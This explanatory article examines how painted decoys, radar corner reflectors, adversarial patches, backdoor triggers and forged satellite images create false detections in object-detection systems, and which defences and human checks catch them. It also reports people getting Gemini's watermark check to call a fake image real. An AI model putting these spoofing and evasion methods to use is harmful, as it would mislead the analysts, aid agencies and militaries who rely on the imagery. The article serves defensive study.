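In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, an overhead image of three painted fighters, with a crater in the middle one, seemed to show that painted aircraft had drawn a real attack. According to Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, one Facebook post with the image received more than 224,000 reactions. The post said that the United States had mistaken the paintings for real jets and that Iran had used the same trick at over a hundred bases.

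The image was AI-generated, so it is not evidence that painted aircraft fool anyone. Islam and the news agency AFP both found Google's invisible watermark in it. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, adds that the coordinates on the image were gibberish. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that the claim of confirmation by Iran was false.

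A forger can also generate a decoy in an image instead of painting one, but unlike a painted aircraft, it appears only in the forged file. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses fake pictures of HIMARS rocket launchers at chosen locations. Image generators that follow the edges in a reference image are especially useful for this because they are less likely to draw a vehicle with the wrong number of axles.

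### Bright spots on radar

Paint does little against radar, which responds to shape and material rather than colour. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says that a decoy that looks like a tank to the eye may look like something else in a radar image. In June 2026 the company, which operates radar satellites, helped the Danish armed forces test decoys, including metal ones built to imitate the radar echo of real equipment. ICEYE says its satellites and software can tell decoys from real targets, but it sells this service and gives no detection rates.

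The simplest radar decoy is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles to one another, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse bounces off all three plates, and each bounce reverses one part of its direction, so the pulse returns the way it came. Engineers describe the strength of an echo by the radar cross section, the size of an ideal reflector that would send back the same amount. For square plates of side L and a radar wavelength λ, its maximum is

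σ = 12πL⁴ / λ²

Doubling the side therefore makes the echo 16 times as strong. *Satellite Backscatter Connectivity using Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Ecola, Yen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reflector with 56-centimetre sides, which has a cross section of about 1,200 square metres for Sentinel-1 and shows up well from 693 kilometres away. Sentinel-1 resolves areas of about 3 × 22 metres. If each square metre of ground had a cross section of 0.1 square metres, the whole area would have a cross section of 6.6 square metres, and the corner reflector would be about 180 times as bright.

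Ecola and colleagues wanted to send data to the satellite by switching reflectors on and off, so they didn't test whether a detector would report one as an object. The reflector also has to point towards the radar, but they could calculate the direction from the satellite's orbit.

A bright spot is a more convincing decoy for an object that covers only a few pixels. In a Sentinel-1 image, a small ship may cover only a few bright pixels, so a reflector on a raft could plausibly pass for one. In a radar image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 7-metre vehicle is about 23 pixels long, so a single spot looks much less like it.

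*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gives some support for this. It simulated reflectors about 30 centimetres wide in radar images of military vehicles. Scattering the reflectors at random left the detector's mAP at 57, so they probably produced few confident false vehicles, although mAP is a poor measure of this. Placing them on the vehicles cut mAP to 32, but that tests interference with real objects rather than the creation of false ones. Retraining the detector on such images brought its mAP back to 56.

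*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, the 2026 radar study mentioned earlier, did count false alarms. Its patch darkens a real ship in a computed pattern instead of adding a bright spot. The table compares this patch with three other computed patches on a YOLOv5 ship detector. The attackers had white-box access to the detector.

| Patch | False alarms per image | Real ships missed |
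|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| DPatch | 0.052 | 6.5% |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 0.143 | 8.7% |
| Patch adapted from image classification | 0.668 | 30.4% |
| Attenuation patch | 1.021 | 41.3% |

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, false alarms rose from about one in 23 images to about one per image. The increase was a side effect of an attack modelled on jamming that conceals ships. One possible reason is that the detector drew boxes around fragments of a partly darkened ship. The comparison also favours the attenuation patch, because the team placed it using the ships' known positions but placed the other patches at random. The team tested the attack only on image files. In practice, an attacker would have to transmit a precisely controlled signal to the radar, which is much harder than setting out a metal reflector.

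### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers often have cheaper and more effective methods than adversarial attacks, but they studied hiding objects and left decoys for future work. In their account of the desert test, patches on the Jeep made detectors detect it as two objects from 100 feet (30 metres) up. This would be a small creation effect, although Hartnett and colleagues reported no such effect. Neither account describes a painted or dummy vehicle for comparison.

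One comparison of simple and computed methods used recordings of speech. A speaker-identification model was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered recordings, 70 percent after a computed attack, and 32 percent after a slight reduction in the sampling rate. The computed attack was at a disadvantage because its designers had aimed it at models that transcribe speech rather than identify speakers.

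Computed placement did much better than random placement in a radar simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated placing four corner reflectors on and around a real vehicle to make a classifier report the wrong type. The attack succeeded 69.1 percent of the time with computed positions and angles, but only 7.4 percent with random ones that still covered every direction. Because the reflectors were the same, this is strong evidence that their arrangement matters, at least in simulation. But the attack needs a real vehicle, and randomly placed reflectors are a poor substitute for a decoy. A fairer comparison would be with an arrangement that copies the echo of the false vehicle type.

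Computed patterns may still be useful where a decoy would be too large or too obvious. In BadDet, a planted trigger made the detector report a nonexistent person in a box more than 20 times the trigger's area, whereas a painted bomber has to be about as large as a real one. A pattern might also pass for an ordinary roof marking, but it wouldn't convince an analyst that there was an aircraft, as a good decoy might.

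A proper test would put a painted silhouette, a computed pattern and a random pattern on similar patches of tarmac, all the same size, near a real aircraft and an empty patch. It would need to measure:

- how often a detector draws an aircraft box at each spot with a score above the operator's threshold
- whether the computed pattern also works on detectors for which nobody designed it
- how often analysts report an aircraft there
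- how the results change with the ground sample distance, the season and the viewing angle.

If two methods succeed at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent images of each that would usually reveal the difference is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This assumes a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50 and 30 percent, n is about 90, or three months of clear daily images. A much cheaper start would be to run several public detectors on existing images of Engels-2, where painted and real bombers stood side by side, and compare the scores for the two kinds.

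## Whether false detections can be filtered out

Operators can't stop people from painting silhouettes on runways or editing image files, but software can try to remove the resulting false detections before anyone acts on them. However, most defences against adversarial patches are designed to recover hidden objects, and they may do nothing to remove detections of objects that don't exist.

### Looking for the patch itself

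A computed patch often has a dense, colourful texture unlike anything else in an overhead image, so a second detector could look for the patch. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tried this with ten patches that other researchers had designed to hide people or aircraft. He pasted them into satellite images, trained a detector to recognise all ten and tested it on 1,029 other images. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1.

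An attacker is more likely to compute a new patch. Van Etten therefore made 24 more, most to hide vehicles in drone images and a few to make the vehicle detector confuse one type of vehicle with another. He trained a general patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. Its F1 score averaged 0.75 on the ten training patches and 0.64 on the other 14. For all ten training patches and ten of the others, the patch detector found the patches more reliably than the vehicle detector found the vehicles underneath. The vehicle detector was fairly easy to outperform, however, because its F1 score averaged only 0.55 even without patches.

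Two black-and-white patches almost escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them disrupted the vehicle detector more than any other patch. Van Etten suspects that the two were hard to detect because they lacked the colours of the training patches. However, two training patches have "gray" in their names, as do two new ones that scored 0.89, so colour may not be the whole explanation. An attacker who can run the patch detector could keep trying designs until one goes undetected.

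Van Etten tested only patches on real vehicles. He left for future work whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make software report a full car park. Tang and colleagues' aerial patches address part of that question because they create false detections, but nobody seems to have published a test of a patch detector on such patches. A patch detector should work fairly well on them, since a patch on open ground is at least as visible as one on a car roof. Software could then delete any box that overlaps the patch, or send the image to an analyst.

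*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists several related methods that mask a suspected patch before the object detector runs. None would catch a painted bomber, a forged airliner or a rock, because these contain no patch. The methods can also raise false alarms. If a patch detector wrongly flagged one tile in 1,000, it would flag one or two, on average, in a satellite scene of 1,500 tiles.

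### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Each step has two parts. The software first looks for the change δ that most damages the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the damage:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the correct list of objects and L is the training loss. If the attack takes ten rounds, each training step needs about eleven times as much computing as usual.

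In principle, adversarial training covers false detections as well as hidden objects, because both raise the loss. Most candidate boxes in an overhead image are empty, so the most damaging change to the image will often be one that makes the model report objects in them. But if a model is trained only against hiding attacks, its training does little to teach it to leave empty boxes empty. The RAND team restored nearly all of the lost performance by retraining on radar images with corner reflectors, but this work mainly tested interference with real vehicles.

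Lébé and colleagues built limits on amplification into their detector, which only partly protected it against creation attacks. Their result is still the best evidence that changing a model can protect it against these attacks. Adversarial training, a different method, also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as the limits do, and its protection may not extend to stronger attacks or to kinds that were absent from training.

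A simpler kind of retraining may help more with everyday errors. When analysts confirm that a reported ship is a rock, the operator can add the image to the training set, labeled as containing no ship. The operator could do the same with painted aircraft if the images are sharp enough to show that the aircraft are flat. In coarse images, painted and real aircraft may look the same, and retraining would then teach the detector to miss real aircraft too.

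### Resizing and smoothing

Changing the image slightly before the detector processes it can stop a finely tuned pattern from working. In the desert study by Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking a patch in an image file by about a tenth was enough to remove its effect.

The toy detector from earlier shows why smoothing can work. Shifting every pixel value by two brightness steps raised the logit of empty tarmac by 4.8. Suppose the software first replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Each pixel then keeps only a ninth of its own shift, and if the detector's weights have unrelated signs, the shifts of its eight neighbours mostly cancel. The logit rises by only about 0.5, which raises the score from 0.02 to 0.03.

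But an attacker who knows about the smoothing can account for it and choose shifts that still add up afterwards. In the toy detector, this recovers about 27 percent of the original effect. Shifts of between five and six brightness steps, still less than the eight Chow and colleagues allowed, would then push the score past a threshold of 0.4.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested defences that process the image to weaken a patch, and found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most of them. These defences were for image classifiers, so the failures were wrong labels rather than false detections or missed objects.

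Smoothing is still worth trying against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but it does more damage to overhead images than to most photographs, because a car 15 pixels long has little detail to lose. Smoothing does little against a painted aircraft, which may even look more convincing with blurred edges.

### Guarantees against patches

Because attackers can adapt to a defence, some researchers look for mathematical guarantees. A certified defence proves, for a particular image, that no patch up to a certain size can cause a certain kind of error. Chiang and colleagues introduced the first certified defence against patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a version that may raise a warning instead of giving the right answer. An image counts as certified if every patch that would change its label also triggers the warning.

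For a model that gives each image one label, a guarantee that an attack cannot change the label also covers creation attacks, since a false "hospital" or "cloudy" is a changed label. Guarantees are harder to make for object detectors because they report many boxes per image. The two best-known guarantees for detectors cover only hiding attacks.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, run an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where there are objects of any kind. Each output of the second network depends on only a small window of the image, which limits the damage a patch can do. If the patch is p pixels wide, the window r pixels wide and neighbouring windows s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

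⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

outputs in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and a spacing of 8, that is 8 × 8 outputs out of 48 × 48, or about 3 percent. If the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm.

In the opposite case, when the second network does not support a box, the system raises no alarm. Xiang and Mittal designed it this way because the second network misses many real objects. But a successful creation attack may also produce an unsupported box, and the system passes that box on to the user.

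*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers parts of the image instead. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and covers each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 partly covered images. In some of them the patch is completely covered, and the detector can find the real object there if enough of it is still visible. The table shows the share of real objects in everyday photographs that no single patch covering 1 percent of the image can hide. For DetectorGuard, an alarm also counts as success.

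| Defence and photographs | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The figures would probably be lower for overhead images, because DetectorGuard protects small objects less well and most objects in these images are small. ObjectSeeker also has to run the detector 120 extra times for every tile.

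ObjectSeeker can't remove a false detection, because it keeps every box from the original image and only adds more. If a patch makes the detector report an aircraft, that box stays. The patch also remains visible in many of the half-covered copies of the image that ObjectSeeker checks, where it could produce more false boxes.

The same half-covered images could in principle help against creation attacks if the software used a stricter rule and kept a box only when it appears in every image that leaves its location uncovered. This rule would usually remove a false box some distance from the patch, because the box would disappear once the patch was covered, but a false box on the patch itself would remain. The rule would also make hiding easier, because an attacker would only have to make the detector miss a real aircraft in one of those images.

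Xiang and Mittal suggest adding a separate patch-resistant classifier that would check each reported box and delete those it considers background. They offer no proof for this addition, but it should work when the patch takes up a small part of the box. It might also catch false boxes from a backdoor like the one in BadDet, whose trigger covers less than a twentieth of the box, as long as the classifier's own training data is clean. When the patch fills most of the box, the system may still report an object there. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct class, but for someone counting aircraft, a printed sheet reported as an aircraft is still a false detection.

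### More bands for the cloud detector

One defence has done well in a direct test against a creation attack. Du and colleagues, who designed the painted pattern that makes a satellite's software report cloud, tried three changes to the cloud detector: giving it all 13 Sentinel-2 bands instead of three, doubling its size with wider layers, and doubling its size with more layers. They computed a new pattern against each version, so the attack was adapted to each defence.

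| Cloud detector | Clear test images called cloudy | Average cloud score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 bands | 81% | 0.75 |
| 13 bands | 4% | 0.14 |
| Wider layers | 62% | 0.60 |
| More layers | 75% | 0.73 |

Using all 13 bands nearly eliminated the false clouds, while doubling the size of the network helped much less. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker finds it harder to control so many bands at once. Real paints make this harder still, because a paint that looks like cloud in blue and near-infrared light may look different in short-wave infrared.

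The defence made the detectors slightly less accurate on ordinary images, and it requires a more powerful computer on the satellite. It was tested digitally, and only against the version of the attack that favours colours close to single paints. Someone who edits the image file isn't limited to real paints and can set all 13 bands freely, so the extra bands would probably protect less against a digital attack.

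### Recognising forged scenes

Software has to detect that an image is fake before it can filter out a forged airliner. Forensic classifiers do this by learning small differences between generated images and those from a real sensor. For example, many generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave faint, regular patterns.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues compared the colours, spatial detail and frequencies of real images with those of fake city images they had made with CycleGAN. Their dataset contains 4,032 fake images and as many real ones. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) report in *GDD* that modern classifiers trained on part of this dataset correctly label 98 to 100 percent of the rest. The same classifiers score only 45 to 64 percent on newer forgeries, where guessing would give 50.

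Arndt and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a harder test for satellite and aerial images. They trained five classifiers on fakes from five generators and real images from three collections, then ran three tests. The first used the same generators and collections, the second used fakes from three new generators, and the third also used real images from new collections. The table shows the share of images each classifier labelled correctly. The last column shows each classifier's false alarms in the third test.

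| Classifier | Known generators | New generators | New generators and new real sources | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

A classifier can fairly easily recognise images from a generator it already knows. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a tiny network with a single convolution layer scored 93 to 99 percent on satellite images from the generator SDXL after training on other SDXL images. Images from new generators or new sensors are harder to classify. *SimLBR* (2026) describes a classifier that learns a tight boundary around real images and treats everything outside it as fake, which is meant to make it work on any generator. Arndt and colleagues point out that a real image from an unfamiliar sensor can also fall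 outside the boundary. The classifiers had particular trouble with real images that were cloudy, low in contrast or nearly featureless.

The five classifiers also have a serious weakness that the averages don't show. They missed between 42 and 70 percent of the fakes made by RSPaint, one of the new generators. DINOv3-sup, which had the best overall score in the third test, missed the most. RSPaint changes part of an image to match a request, which is close to what a forger would do to add an airliner. All five classifiers did much better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose fakes often had telltale symmetries and grids of tiny buildings.

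More training images don't necessarily help. Classifiers trained on RSFAKE-1M, which contains half a million fakes, scored only 47 to 72 percent on the images from Arndt and colleagues. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 images from two older collections, Zhao's set and DM-AER, so good results there may not carry over to newer fakes. Classifiers may fail on new fakes partly because they rely on what an image shows rather than on signs of manipulation. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers of everyday images often keep doing this. If most of the fakes in a training set showed suburbs, for example, a classifier might label real images of suburbs as fake.

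Even a fairly accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms where forgeries are rare. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images were forged, DINOv3-sup would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 700 real images, at the rates in the third test.

Knowing which pixels someone has changed would be more helpful to a user who wants to remove one false aircraft. Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, a program that maps the altered area. After training on their data, it had an F1 score of 0.80 on similar forgeries. A version trained on an older collection scored 0.95 on that collection but only 0.27 on theirs.

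One of the hardest cases to detect was an object copied from one place to another within the same image. This is worrying because copying is an easy way to create a false aircraft. The copy is real sensor data, has the right size and casts a shadow in the right direction unless the forger rotates it. No generator is involved, so a classifier that detects signs of generated imagery may miss the copy.

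### Invisible watermarks

The company that runs a generator can make its images easier to recognise by adding an invisible watermark. Google's version, SynthID, makes faint changes to the pixels that a matching program can detect. A simple watermark shows how such a mark can be both invisible and readable. Suppose the generator raises or lowers each of n pixels by one brightness step, following a secret pattern. The checker multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern, and adds up the results. The watermark contributes n to the total. If the picture's own brightness varies by about 20 steps, and neighbouring pixels vary independently, it contributes random noise of about 20√n. The watermark therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of

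n / (20√n) = √n / 20

For a 512 × 512 image, this factor is about 26, which makes the watermark unmistakable. Cropping the image to 1 percent of its area reduces the factor to 2.6, and the checker could easily miss the watermark or report one that isn't there. SynthID is more sophisticated, but any watermark becomes harder to read as less of the image survives. Clubic's *Le nouvel outil d'IA de Google Earth est déjà détourné* (2026) reports that in a Reuters test of Meta's watermark, the checker recognised only 45 percent of 40 cropped images.

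Google briefly added an image generator to Google Earth in July 2026 and defended it by saying that anyone unsure about an image could check it for the SynthID watermark with the Gemini app or Google Lens. Matt Korda replied in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that researchers had quickly disproved this. According to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026), the BBC found that the watermark worked on images from Google Earth, but that people could get around the check and make Gemini call a fake image real. An image that passes the check may therefore still be fake, though these tests don't show how often the check fails.

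Clubic also reports that Digital Digging, the site of investigator Henk van Ess, fooled a detector from the company Hive with an altered Google Earth video that carried Google's SynthID watermark. This is weaker evidence against the watermark because Hive's detector is not Google's own check.

The check can also be wrong about real images. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. False alarms matter for satellite images because someone could use one to discredit a real image of a bombed school.

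Watermarks are more useful to an automated system, which can check every file as it arrives, than to a casual viewer. A detected watermark is fairly good evidence that a generator produced or changed the image. This check has already helped expose the fake image of painted Iranian fighters.

More generators should watermark their output in future. According to Clubic, EU law has required new systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, and gave systems already on the market until 2 December. But a forger can run an open model without the marking step, or copy and paste an aircraft into an image without using a generator.

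### Signing images from sensor to user

A digital signature lets the user check that an image is genuine instead of looking for signs that it is fake. The satellite or its operator first computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and then signs the hash with a secret key:

h = hash(image)

s = sign(secret key, h)

The user computes the hash of the file they received and checks it against the signature s with the matching public key. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so the check fails. Without the secret key, a forger can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

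Signatures are harder to use with satellite images, because orthorectification, atmospheric correction and tiling all change the file. The original signature no longer matches after the first of these steps. Each program therefore has to sign its output, along with a record of what it did and the hash of the file it started with. The user can then trace the image back to the sensor.

A signature would stop the faint perturbations that Chow and colleagues used as well as forged scenes, because the perturbations have to be added to a file after capture and would break the signature. A failed signature shows for certain that the file isn't the one the operator signed, while a classifier can only estimate whether an image is fake. The mismatch could still have a harmless cause, such as a damaged download.

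Digital signatures protect an image only if the secret keys and the computers that use them are secure. An attacker who steals a key, or gets into the system before the image is signed, can make a forgery look genuine. Signatures also disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website compresses the picture again. Most satellite images that circulate online have probably lost any signature they once had, so a missing signature does not indicate forgery.

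Checking image signatures could also keep forged scenes out of training data, but it wouldn't prevent false labels. Someone who could change only the labels could still train a model to report a particular kind of roof as an aircraft.

A digital signature shows where an image came from, but not whether the objects in it are what they seem. If a satellite photographed a printed patch, a painted bomber or a rock that looks like a ship, the signature would be valid even when the detector reported an object that was not there. To catch these errors, operators need other sensors, later images or a person to check.

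## What false detections cost when a system scans millions of images

The amount of checking an operator has to do depends mostly on how rare the target is. Even a detector that seldom makes a mistake on empty ground will produce mostly false detections if nearly all the ground is empty.

### A hundred objects in a million tiles

Suppose an operator scans a million tiles, and 100 of them contain a real object. The detector has a recall of 90 percent, so it reports 90 of these objects. It also reports an object in 0.1 percent of the empty tiles, or about 1,000 of them. Precision is then

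90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

In a test where half the tiles contained an object, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9 percent.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China. The detector's error rates on test images, which had one real site for every four empty places, imply a precision of about 99 percent. In the full search, which covered 19.7 million overlapping pieces of imagery, the detector found all 16 known sites but also reported 338 places that had none, so its precision was 4.5 percent.

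Common objects are much easier to detect accurately. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports 90 percent recall and 85 percent precision in a blind test on fracking wells in North Dakota, where such wells are common.

A follow-up check can greatly increase precision. If it starts with 90 true and about 1,000 false reports, and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones, 81 true and 10 false reports remain, and precision rises to 89 percent. However, the system then misses nine more real objects.

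Now suppose an attacker plants 50 objects that fool both the detector and the follow-up check.

| Stage | True reports | Ordinary false reports | Planted objects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 8% |
| After the follow-up check | 81 | 10 | 0 | 89% |
| Detector alone, with planting | 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 8% |
| After the follow-up check, with planting | 81 | 10 | 50 | 57% |
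| After one more check of the same kind | 73 | 0.1 | 50 | 59% |

The planted objects hardly matter at first, because ordinary errors outnumber them twenty to one. After the follow-up check, 50 of the 60 false reports are planted objects. Another check of the same kind removes almost all of the 10 remaining ordinary errors but none of the planted objects, so precision barely improves.

### Checks that repeat the detector's mistakes

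The rise to 89 percent assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that the follow-up check accepts 1 percent of false reports whatever caused them. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 false reports come from sheds that look like the target to both the detector and the follow-up check. All 100 pass, along with 9 of the other 900, and precision is only 43 percent, even though no one has tried to fool the system.

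Cannaday and colleagues followed up by running other detectors on the same images to look for parts of a missile site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles. A small neural network combined the results. This kept all 16 real sites and 39 of the 338 false ones, which raised precision to 29 percent. Another version reached 58 percent but lost a real site. The version that kept every real site let through 12 percent of the false reports, far more than the 1 percent in the example. One likely reason is that places that resemble missile sites often have features that resemble launch pads too. The results may also overstate how well the check works, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and had only 16 real sites to test them on.

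A check that uses different evidence should do better, but the right evidence depends on what caused the error. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each check would expose a false detection from an ordinary optical image.

| Cause | Analyst with the same image | Radar image | Later optical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Likely | Likely | Unlikely with the same detector |
| Painted aircraft | Likely if the image is sharp | Likely | Possible, because it never moves |
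| Metal dummy | Possible | Unlikely if it copies the radar echo | Possible, if nobody moves it |
| Forged image file | Unlikely | Likely | Likely for a building, unlikely for an aircraft |
| Rock that looks like a ship | Depends on sharpness | Unlikely | Likely, because it never moves |

Radar is a good check on painted or printed patterns, but a radar satellite usually passes at a different time, so a ship missing from the radar image may have left. Cannaday and colleagues planned to combine radar with images from several dates in later work, so their results don't show how much either would help.

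Comparing images from different dates removes false detections with brief causes, such as whitecaps, but not those with lasting causes. Suppose an operator looking for fixed sites accepts only objects that the detector reports in the same place on two dates. If 700 of the 1,000 false reports have brief causes, about one of them will recur by chance. If the other 300 come from roofs and rocks that the detector misreads every time, all 300 remain, and precision is about 21 percent. An operator looking for ships can instead discard anything that never moves, as Skylight's radar model learned to do, but this can also discard a ship that stays in port.

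Ground records, such as land registers, nautical charts and ships' radio broadcasts, don't depend on the image, so an attacker who paints a runway or edits an image file doesn't change them. But these records rarely list things that move, and they go out of date.

### What analysts do with the boxes

Human review is the most common check, and it works well against printed patches because an analyst can see that they are not aircraft. But the review is not fully independent, because the analyst usually sees the detector's output along with the image.

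The most relevant experiment used 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, gave them images that contained real targets and lookalikes, with red boxes around some of the objects. They told the analysts what share of the boxes were right, which is the precision of the simulated system. The table compares these results with the analysts' performance on similar images without boxes.

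| Precision of the boxes | Real targets marked, without and with boxes | Lookalikes marked, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

The boxes changed how willing the analysts were to report a target, but apparently not how well they could tell real targets from lookalikes. With trusted boxes they found more targets and accepted more false ones, while with poor boxes they became stricter and missed real targets. The study is small, but it suggests that in the example above, analysts might well dismiss many true reports at 8 percent precision. At 89 percent they would tend to accept what they see, and would be more likely to accept a planted object because most earlier detections had been real.

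People with less experience respond in a similar way. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) paid 90 online workers to look for a McDonald's restaurant in satellite images. They found 18 percent of the restaurants unaided, 29 percent with boxes and 34 percent when shading showed how confident the software was. Both aids also led them to report more restaurants in images that had none.

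Marks can also draw attention away from everything else. Kneusel and Mozer describe a study of medical images in which a mark in the wrong place caused twice as many missed targets as no mark. They did not find this effect in their own satellite images. When operators see only what the detector reports, as in the drone system that Adhikari and colleagues describe, they can reject false detections but can't recover an object that a hiding attack has kept the detector from reporting.

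Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured excess trust among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether a drawn aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, and when it was wrong, the rates were roughly 8 and 18 percent, according to the team's statistical model.

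Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of rounds, it appears to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

These rates may understate how much an analyst would trust a detector, because the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Kneusel and Mozer cite a study of radiologists in which marks had little effect if they appeared after a first reading, but made performance worse if they appeared with the image. An operator could mix reported crops with random ones, remove the boxes and ask the analyst to judge each crop before seeing the detector's result.

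Researchers disagree about how strong the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't, and reports much weaker evidence for experts doing their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. But the Israeli analysts were experts looking at familiar images, and the boxes still influenced them.

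### A wasted trip and an action that cannot be undone

Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what happens next. If acting on a true report brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm H, then acting makes sense when precision p satisfies

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that catching an illegal fishing boat is worth ten times the cost of a wasted patrol. A patrol is then worthwhile if the chance that the detection is real exceeds 9 percent, a threshold that even the unchecked detector in the example nearly meets. If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99 percent, and even the follow-up check is not enough to reach it. Nobody can assign a convincing value to a death, but the formula shows why the same list of detections may be reliable enough for sending out a patrol boat but not for choosing targets.

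Checking also takes time. In an earlier missile-site search that Cannaday and colleagues built on, reviewing about 2,100 candidates took 42 minutes, or just over a second each. Methane plumes take much longer to check. In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026), analysts needed about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm from the space instrument EMIT, because they looked at the buildings below in sharper images and compared earlier scenes. Searching a whole scene by hand took 0.61 minutes, so rejecting one convincing false alarm took as long as about 17 manual searches.

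One person would need about four weeks to check the 1,000 false reports in the example at 10 minutes each. An attacker who wants to slow an agency down could therefore succeed even if the analysts reject every planted object.

### Maps and population estimates

False buildings do limited harm to a total if the map's makers know the error rates. The number of real buildings is roughly

reported buildings × precision / recall

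If software finds 900 of the 1,000 houses in a district and adds 200 false ones, it reports 1,100. Its precision is about 82 percent and its recall is 90 percent. Multiplying the reported count by precision and dividing by recall gives the correct total of 1,000. This correction doesn't identify which of the 1,100 detections are false, and it works only with error rates measured in the same kind of place.

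False detections distort population estimates most in sparsely populated areas. Suppose 1,000 square kilometres of desert contain 20 houses, and the software adds one false building per square kilometre. At five people per house, an aid agency would plan for 5,100 people where 100 live. It can correct the plan after a visit, but food or vaccines may already have gone to the wrong place.

The French tax authority runs software on aerial photographs to find undeclared structures, according to impots.gouv.fr's *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*. A false detection could lead to a wrong tax demand for the owner, which is unpleasant but reversible.

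### Forests, fishing and disasters

According to Visão Agro, the Brazilian state development bank BNDES refused farmers about 728 million reais of credit between February 2023 and December 2024 because of satellite deforestation alerts from the monitoring platform MapBiomas. That was 0.92 percent of the credit requested. The bank counted 3,461 active alerts among nearly 309,000 applications. If 5 percent of those alerts were wrong, they would affect about 170 applications.

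A national rule extends this kind of check to other lenders. Banks must use PRODES, the government's satellite map of deforestation, to check whether a property has lost native vegetation since July 2019, according to the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*. The rule was due to start in April 2026 for larger properties, but RegAlert's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) reports that the authorities have moved the start to January 2027 for those properties and January 2028 for small ones.

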